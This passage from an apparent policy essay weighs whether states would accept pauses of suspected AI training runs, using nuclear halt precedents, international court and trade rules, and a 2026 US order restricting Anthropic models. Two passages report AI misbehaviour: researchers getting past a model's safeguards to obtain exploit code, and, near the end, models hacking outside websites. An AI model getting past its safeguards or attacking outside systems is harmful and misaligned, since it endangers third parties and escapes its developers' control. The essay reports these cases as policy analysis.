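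Iran cared about this wording because a legal obligation would have made any restart a violation. The Paris agreement already described the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". An Iranian government spokesman, quoted by the state news agency IRNA (2004), said Iran alone would decide the suspension's scope and length. The Board had asked for an immediate suspension that September, but Iran kept producing the gas for centrifuges until November 22, according to the Board's resolution, published by the Acronym Institute. Iran then stopped this work under the Paris agreement, which it had helped write.

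The Paris agreement set no end date for the suspension, which would last as long as negotiations on a permanent settlement continued. Iran therefore had reason to worry that the Europeans would keep talking indefinitely. In August 2005 the Europeans offered cooperation on nuclear power if Iran committed not to make its own reactor fuel. Iran rejected the offer, restarted uranium conversion on August 8, and resumed enrichment early in 2006.

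The halt slowed Iran less than it seemed to. Hassan Rouhani, who led the Iranian negotiators, said in a speech published in 2005 that Iran had used the time during the talks to finish its conversion plant at Isfahan. The first suspension covered enrichment but allowed construction there to continue. A state with a halted training run could similarly use the time to improve its algorithms or prepare data.

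In 2006, six governments, this time including the United States, offered Iran help with power reactors and trade if it suspended enrichment first. On July 31, the Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment within a month, under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which provides for temporary measures that do not prejudge the parties' claims. Iran refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a right to enrich, and the first sanctions followed in December.

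Iran may have refused because it was ordered rather than asked to pause, but any of three other changes by 2006 might also explain the refusal. Iran had a new, more hard-line president, it had working centrifuges, and two suspensions had already ended without the settlement it wanted.

The 2014 halt was initially set to last six months. Iran and the six governments extended it several times, first until November 24, 2014, and the IAEA (2014) added monitoring to its normal inspections. The halt led to the 2015 deal, which shows that a temporary restriction can hold long enough for the parties to reach a settlement. Iran also had a financial reason to comply, because it was receiving part of its frozen money in installments and would have lost the rest by restarting.

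### North Korea's freeze and the tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered air strikes. An agreement in October ended the crisis. It froze the known plutonium plants but let North Korea postpone inspections of two suspected waste sites until the power reactors it had been promised were well under construction. Construction fell years behind schedule, so inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years without being able to settle the original dispute over how much plutonium North Korea had made.

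During the freeze, about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, stayed in North Korea under seal. When the agreement collapsed in December 2002, North Korea removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. By its own account, it had finished separating the plutonium by mid-2003. Similarly, if the operator of a halted cluster kept a checkpoint, it could resume training from there if the pause collapsed.

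The freeze had nearly failed once before because of a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. In August 1998, American newspapers reported that U.S. intelligence had found a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from the frozen plants. According to *Kumchangni*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, a South Korean opposition lawmaker claimed in October that reactors and a plutonium separation plant would open there within four to six years. The evidence offered was the electric wiring, the reported involvement of elite engineers and a dam that might supply cooling water.

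American experts did not enter the tunnels until May 1999, nine months after the first reports. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* describes four rounds of talks, in which North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million. The United States refused to pay for access but agreed to a project to improve North Korean potato harvests. It also gave more food aid, which it said was unconnected. Members of Congress threatened to cut off the money for the fuel oil and eventually released it only on condition that the president certify North Korea's compliance.

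Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site, measuring and filming the underground areas. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reports that almost all the tunnels were bare rock and that the team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The US government concluded that the site contained no reactor or separation plant and was unsuitable for a reactor of the type at Yongbyon, though substantial changes could make it usable. A second team found the tunnels still empty a year later, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

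The talks over Kumchang-ri covered access to the site but not a halt to work there. If North Korea had also had to stop work until the visit, it would have lost nine months over a false suspicion, largely because of its own bargaining. An AI agreement would have to specify who bears the loss from such a delay.

### What an international court can order

The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, can order provisional measures in a case before deciding who is right. The state asking for them has to show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final judgment.

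A suspected training run would meet the last part of this test fairly easily, because nobody can reliably undo a finished run and the remaining time is short. Plausibility would depend on the alarm. One reading from a sensor with frequent false alarms might not be enough, but a confirmed alarm combined with a missing log probably would be.

The court can also act within days. In 2022, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine brought its case. An order that fast would be just in time for run B if it were obeyed, but Russia did not obey. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* notes that two years later the court found it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. A quick test can therefore lead to an order in a case that later partly fails.

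The International Court of Justice settled a long argument in the LaGrand case in 2001 by ruling that its provisional measures are legally binding. States have since complied with the substance of these measures in about half of cases, according to *In the Public Eye* (2026), an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* adds that the rate is falling. States comply with the court's final judgments much more often.

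Every state that the International Court of Justice has ordered to report on its compliance has done so. But Myanmar filed twelve reports in its genocide case, totaling nearly 1,600 pages, and Völkerrechtsblog still counts it among the states that did not comply with the substance of the court's orders. Filing a report is much easier for a government than stopping what it is doing. For an AI cluster, a promise to send daily logs would likewise be easier to obtain than a shutdown, and worth correspondingly less.

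The figure of one half is not a forecast for AI disputes, because the orders range from postponing an execution to ending a war, and several recent ones went to governments engaged in armed conflicts. The court would also need jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor China accepts in general, so both would have to agree to it in the treaty.

### How trade rules limit a provisional penalty

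Trade law gives the accused party more protection. Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. Under the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, an importing country investigating suspected dumping can collect a provisional duty before the investigation ends. It must first announce the investigation, give the exporters a chance to respond, and make a preliminary finding that dumping is harming its own industry.

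The provisional duty cannot start until at least 60 days after the investigation opens. It normally lasts no more than four months, or six if exporters with a large share of the trade ask for more time. Countries that consider whether a lower duty would be enough can extend these limits to six and nine months. The investigation should take a year and may not take more than 18 months. Exporters get their deposits back if the final finding clears them, or the difference if the final duty is lower than the provisional one.

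These rules make a temporary penalty tolerable for an innocent exporter. But run B would finish a month before a provisional duty could begin. The importing country also collects the duty at its own border, without needing the exporter's cooperation. A refund makes up for most of the exporter's harm because that harm is mostly financial, but an AI developer that loses its place in a race during a pause would be harder to compensate.

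### The U.S. order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use them, as Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal bases for the order, a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation that lets the department impose license requirements by private letter. Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald.

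The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts because the government has not published that evaluation.

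Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. A more precise control would have let Americans keep their access, just as stopping only the disputed job would let a cluster's other users keep working.

On June 26, the department let a group of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests. The company had also promised to address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions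 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

Many critics objected to how the government had reached its decision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had first requested a voluntary pause and what criteria it would use to lift the restrictions. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that such private letters are common for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that one this broad was unprecedented. Mayer Brown adds that the department had previously held that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

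Anthropic disagreed with the U.S. government's order restricting access to its finished models but complied the same day. This is weak evidence that states would accept a pause, because a company operates under its government's laws and courts and faces penalties if it refuses. No international body has that kind of power over the United States or China, and either could leave a treaty. The U.S. government was also both accuser and judge, which a rival state would probably not accept. Finally, the order did not require Anthropic to stop training, and the company kept the weights.

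The case shows that a government can make a company withdraw an AI service within hours. If the United States accepted a treaty pause, it could probably enforce one on its own developers just as fast, although it might need clearer legal authority. But the case may also make other governments fear this power and hesitate to put their own chips under foreign control. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

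### What went with acceptance

In all four nuclear halts, the accused state kept its equipment and could restart. It also received or expected something in return, and inspectors could check the halt without first resolving the whole dispute. Iran's halts did not require it to give up its claim to a right to enrich uranium. Pressure also mattered, as Iran faced the threat of referral to the Security Council in 2003 and 2004, and North Korea agreed after a crisis that could have led to war.

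None of these conditions was enough on its own. Iran turned down an offer in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions, and the court's orders fail about half the time even though they leave the parties' legal claims open. A fixed end date seems to have helped in 2014, but North Korea's freeze had no end date and lasted four times as long.

The cases also cannot show which condition mattered most, because the conditions usually occurred together. The sample includes only four halts, by two governments, and the halts influenced one another. Iran's 2004 suspension was largely an attempt to repair its 2003 suspension, and the negotiators in 2014 knew how both had ended. The sample also omits requests that a state accepted or refused before a dispute became public, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from it.

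Iran and North Korea were also much weaker than the governments pressing them. If the United States or China were accused, it would have less to fear from sanctions and more to lose from a pause, particularly if its rival kept training. But each could offer to pause a comparable cluster of its own in return, whereas Iran's negotiating partners never offered Iran a matching pause.

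## Terms on which an accused state might agree

Suppose inspectors ask the United States or China to halt run B's cluster of 100,000 chips during a 24-day inquiry. Even a state that has done nothing wrong has good reasons to refuse, and an agreement would have to address them before the first alarm.

### The objections of an innocent state

A halt penalizes the accused state even if the agreement doesn't call it a penalty. The state loses the use of its cluster before anyone has proved a violation, and customers, investors and allies may assume that the inspectors had a good reason. A finding in its favor a month later will get less attention than the shutdown did. Many accused states would be innocent, because when violations are rare, even a good sensor raises more false alarms than true ones.

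A rival also has a motive to accuse, since a halt slows its main competitor while the rival loses nothing. Because the MIRI draft gives the United States and China all the monitoring data, each could see roughly when the other's cluster was busiest and raise a concern that week. If the sensors often raise false alarms, the accuser could insist on a full inquiry into each one without having to invent evidence.

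The cluster may also run services that hospitals, banks and government offices depend on. When these services stop, the operator loses revenue and users suffer harm that a refund does not cover.

Military work is harder still, because accounting for every chip-hour might require the state to describe classified projects to its main adversary. If it refuses, others may treat this as a sign of guilt. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. But Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could seem unfair, and a violator would have good reason to call its cluster sensitive.

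Finally, everyone else keeps working during the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Stopping all American AI development for 24 days would use up about 13% of that lead. Halting one cluster would use up much less. An agreement that capped training would also hold the rival back, but only if the rival complied, and the accused state would have to take that on trust while the rival refused to do the same.

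### The price of a 24-day pause

The simplest estimate of the financial loss is what it would cost to rent the same chips for the same period:

cost = chips × hourly price × 24 × days of pause

Using 100,000 chips for 24 days takes 57.6 million chip-hours, so each dollar of hourly rent per chip adds $57.6 million. Rents depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract, so the table uses three assumed rates and a lower estimate based on the purchase price. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Spread over an assumed four years of use, that is 89 cents an hour.

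| Basis | Price per chip-hour | Cost of a 24-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price over four years | $0.89 | $51 million |
| Low rent | $2 | $115 million |
| Middle rent | $3 | $173 million |
| High rent | $6 | $346 million |

At the middle rate, the pause costs $7.2 million a day. A large AI developer or a government could afford this, and it is only 5.5% of what the chips cost to buy. Halting run C's million chips would cost ten times as much. The rental price underestimates the loss if the operator earns more from its services than it would from renting out the chips, and it excludes harm to users and strategic loss. Those excluded losses are probably the larger part of the state's objection, and they have no market price.

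### The case for pausing before proof

Other governments would reply that a fair finding is useless if it comes too late. If the alarm comes on day 10 and the run isn't paused, the 24-day inquiry into run B ends five days after the run does. By then the state may have copied the model to places where inspectors can't find it.

A mistaken pause is also easier to repair than a mistaken decision to wait. The operator can restart a paused run from a checkpoint and be compensated for the lost time, but nobody can take back a model that was finished during the wait. This is a strong argument for pausing when the cluster is only training a model. It is weaker when a hospital depends on the cluster or when a few weeks could decide who leads in AI.

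### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule takes both mistakes into account. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true, *H* the harm that a pause would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause if it is not. A pause is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

In one invented case, the cluster does only research, so the pause costs $173 million, and the harm avoided is $2 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above 8%. In a second invented case, the cluster runs public services, so the pause costs $1 billion. The suspected run is less dangerous, so the harm avoided is also $1 billion, and the pause is worthwhile only if the probability of a violation is above 50%.

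The probability that an alarm is true depends on how often honest clusters set it off. Suppose that one cluster in 1,000 is breaking the agreement in any given month and that the sensors catch 90% of violations. Among 10,000 clusters, ten would be violators, and the sensors would catch nine of them. The stricter rule that Kimpson and colleagues tested gives each honest cluster a false alarm about every 22 months. About 4.5% of honest clusters would therefore set off a false alarm each month, adding about 450 false alarms. Only 2% of alarms would then be true. The table compares that false-alarm rate with two lower ones.

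| Honest clusters with a false alarm each month | Share of alarms that are true | Research cluster | Service cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2% | Keep running | Keep running |
| 0.5% | 15% | Pause | Keep running |
| 0.05% | 64% | Pause | Pause |

A second check can help as much as a better sensor. If an independent test also catches 90% of violations and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, it would confirm about eight of the nine true alarms and 22 of the 450 false ones. The probability that a confirmed alarm is a violation would be about 26%, up from 2% before the test, which is enough to justify pausing the research cluster. If the test takes a day, run B still has 18 days left.

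The harm avoided should include only harm that the pause prevents. If the state has already copied a late checkpoint, or if other governments have no response ready, the pause may achieve nothing. If a pause works only half the time, the harm avoided in the research case falls to $1 billion and the required probability rises from 8% to about 15%.

The rule is least useful when the potential harm is very large, which is the case that most worries supporters of an agreement. If the harm is a trillion dollars, pausing the research cluster is worthwhile whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 0.017%. The assumed share of violators, one in 1,000, is already six times as high, so the rule would justify switching off the cluster without an alarm. Someone who believes in harm on that scale has little use for the sensors until they are good enough to prove innocence, while someone who thinks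 the harm is small would rarely pause anything. The two governments could agree on the sensor readings and still disagree about the pause, so they would do better to settle the values of *H* and *C*, or the required probability, when they negotiate the agreement.

### Who gains from delay

Without a pause in training, a guilty state gains from every day the inquiry lasts. If the state takes two extra days to find a document, run B is two days closer to completion. An innocent state has less to gain from delay, though it may still stall to protect its secrets.

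Under a complete halt, each day of delay costs the accused state $7.2 million at the middle rent, so an innocent state wants to hand over its records quickly. The accuser no longer needs a fast answer and can keep its rival's cluster idle by asking for one more test or questioning a translation. A guilty state still has some reason to stall if it expects the pause to end without a finding or can use the time to improve its algorithms.

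Partial restrictions reduce both problems without eliminating them. When restricted to a quarter of full speed, an honest operator loses $5.4 million a day, while a violator with run B still completes a quarter of a normal day's work each day.

### How the proposed remedies hold up

A fixed expiry date limits what an accuser can gain by prolonging the inquiry, but a guilty state then knows how long it has to hold out. If the pause ends after 24 days, a state that keeps inspectors waiting for 20 days leaves them only four to investigate before it can resume the run. The agreement could stop counting days while the accused state withholds access or records. An accuser would then be tempted to demand records that do not exist, so a neutral official would have to decide who caused each lost day.

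Restricting only the disputed job reduces the damage from delay, which makes delay less valuable to the accuser. If the job uses 1% of the cluster, halting it for 24 days costs $1.7 million, compared with $173 million for the whole cluster. This works as long as the job stays stopped. The narrower restriction does not reduce the cost for run B, which uses every chip.

A matching pause, in which the accuser halts its own comparable cluster, changes the accuser's incentives the most. Each extra day then delays both sides, so neither falls behind. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, uses this logic in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) to support a similar proposal for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that work without trust. Wagman argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too.

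Deciding what counts as a matching pause is hard. Pausing computing power equal to 100,000 H100s would idle less than 7% of Colossus 2 but nearly all of Huawei's data center at Horinger. Pausing equal shares of each country's total computing power would be fairer, but the two sides would first have to agree on the totals. A matching pause also doubles the cost and discourages justified accusations, because the accuser pays $173 million to find out whether it was right. A state that is behind could also set off an alarm at one of its own less important clusters to make the leader halt a better one. The agreement could reduce both problems by making a proven violator repay the accuser, and by requiring a match only when a government, rather than a sensor, requests the pause.

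Compensation from a common fund would answer the objection about lost revenue. Under the MIRI draft, the members of the Executive Council pay for the agreement's regular budget. If the United States and China also contributed equally to a compensation fund, each would pay half the cost of a mistaken pause, or $3.6 million a day. The accuser would then have less reason to prolong the pause, though the accused state would be paying half of its own compensation. The fund should pay only after the inquiry has cleared the state, and not for days the state wasted. Otherwise, an operator with idle chips might prefer the compensation to a quick result.

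If each 100,000-chip cluster had one false alarm every 22 months and each halt lasted 24 days, the compensation fund would have to pay about $95 million a year per cluster. Twenty such clusters would cost $1.9 billion a year, which would give the contributors good reason to spend money on better sensors. The payments would not restore any lead that a state lost while its training run was halted.

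Penalties for bad-faith accusations have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Executive Council can consider making a state that abuses its right to request a challenge inspection pay some of the cost. The MIRI draft lets states complain about misuse of protective actions, such as sabotage, but its articles on inspections and disputes set no penalty for a groundless accusation. Bad faith is hard to prove, and mistaken accusations can be sincere, as American suspicions about the tunnels at Kumchang-ri apparently were. If every mistaken accuser had to pay, governments would keep quiet about correct suspicions when their evidence was weak. Penalizing bad-faith accusations also does little to reduce delay once an inquiry has begun, unless the penalties also cover obstruction by the accuser.

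The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A rival could still keep a cluster idle for most of the year, because 15 consecutive inquiries of 24 days each would fill 360 days. The limit also may not apply to an alarm at a declared cluster, where the draft already requires continuous monitoring. Once a country has had its 20 inspections, a violator there knows it will not face another until the following year, unless the Council agrees to raise the limit. A cap on the total days of pause per cluster would protect an honest operator better. A cap of 48 days a year, for example, would limit its loss to $346 million at the middle rent. Days on which the state blocked the inquiry should not count toward the cap.

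If states consent to a pause when they join the agreement, they avoid the longest delay in the nuclear cases, which was negotiating a halt. Their consent is also easier to get then, because neither government knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. But consent alone does not make either side hurry once the pause has begun, and a state can withdraw it by leaving the agreement. A promise to pause is more credible if the chips stop working without new licenses, as in Petrie's design, although that would make some governments less willing to join.

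Several of these remedies offset one another's weaknesses. Neither side would gain much money by stalling if the terms combined advance consent, an expiry date extended by the length of any obstruction, and compensation only after clearance. Two close rivals would probably also need some form of matching pause, because these terms would not make up for the lost time.

### Who decides

Under a consensus rule like the one for the MIRI draft's two-member Executive Council, the accused state votes on its own case. This limits even the most powerful tool the draft envisages, chips that the Council could disable remotely if nobody can verify compliance. The member that owns the chips would have to agree to disable them.

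The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote on a challenge inspection, which is reasonable on a council with 41 members. On a council of two, nobody would be left to vote when one member accused the other. Excluding only the accused would make the accuser the sole judge, and an American or Chinese government would be very unlikely to accept that.

An automatic rule avoids the veto and is fast enough even for run A. But it would treat the research and service clusters in the earlier example alike, although one needs a probability of 8% and the other 50%. It would also halt a cluster when a cable came loose or someone hacked a sensor to cause a shutdown.

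The parties could combine the two approaches by making the first three days of a pause automatic and requiring a decision to extend it. A false alarm would then cost $22 million instead of $173 million, and a compliant cluster with a false alarm every 22 months would lose about 0.5% of its time instead of 3.5%. Three days are enough to test the sensor, save the records and hear a first explanation. A small panel could then apply the agreed probability to decide whether to extend the pause. Each government might name one member, and they could choose a chair together before any dispute arose. The chair would cast the deciding vote in most hard cases and face heavy pressure from both governments.

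The parties would also have to decide what happens to the pause if the panel does not reach a decision. Deadlock would benefit the accused state if the pause lapsed and the accuser if it continued. Under the decision rule, the pause should continue where the suspected run is very dangerous and lapse where many people depend on the cluster.

The MIRI draft's emergency power over training thresholds is a possible model. It lets the head of the technical body act for 30 days without the Council's approval. A similar power to order pauses would cover a 24-day inquiry with six days to spare, if the drafters exempted it from each member's veto over the technical body. Neither the United States nor China could dismiss the head alone, because recall also takes consensus. But the head needs the support of both for a second four-year term, and so might hesitate to halt an American or Chinese cluster.

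### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk about dangerous AI but have not publicly offered each other anything like these inspections. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but the meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. The two leaders also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

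U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention inspections. A channel for these alerts could carry the first notice of an alarm and the first explanation, which might settle the easy cases, but it would not give anyone access to a data center.

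Nine days later, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI's bad elements needed careful management. But he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A call for cooperation is still far from an agreement to let American inspectors halt a Chinese cluster.

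BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed that day to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. This claim is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech, and a news aggregator's report is weak evidence for it. The same report says the United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, also describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

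Some American analysts reject any agreement. The fullest case is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), by Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They also argue that because China is behind in leading models and the chips to run them, any limit that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control as cases in which democracies kept their promises and their adversaries did not.

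Dodge and Hochberg also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change for an inspector to find. They add that chip-hours, model weights and engineering talent are all hard to inspect or cap. They say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing much of this argument, and that they edited it. They propose that the United States use its control over chips and chipmaking tools to deny China access to them, which would not require China's cooperation.

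Their point about unequal compliance applies directly to a pause. When the U.S. government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company complied the same day, so a rival could reasonably expect equally fast compliance after a treaty alarm. Americans have no similar evidence about China. Inspectors and power meters at both sites would reduce the problem for declared clusters, because a cluster that draws no power is not training anything, regardless of how the country's courts work.

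The argument about verification is weaker. It is mostly about how people use a finished model, whereas a cap on training requires inspectors to detect training and count chips. Sensors have detected training in tests. Dodge and Hochberg have evidence that chips are hard to track. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted NVIDIA chips, and a Reuters review found 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. A secret cluster built with such chips would escape the monitors. But the same leaks would undermine Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, which depends on keeping chips out of China.

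*America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically stronger power. It adds that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made officials wary of deals that could slow China down or keep it in second place. Some also worry that sharing safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets. Each side suspects that a limit would mainly benefit the other, which is one more reason to make any pause apply to both.

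Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful about the technical side. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on the development of advanced models. But before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement between the two leaders, and by early December little had happened to contradict that prediction.

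Some of the companies that would have to stop work are more open to limits than the U.S. government is. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes Anthropic as supporting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models in July, after their models hacked outside websites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Both companies chose when to stop and restart, but an accused state would have to give up at least part of that choice.
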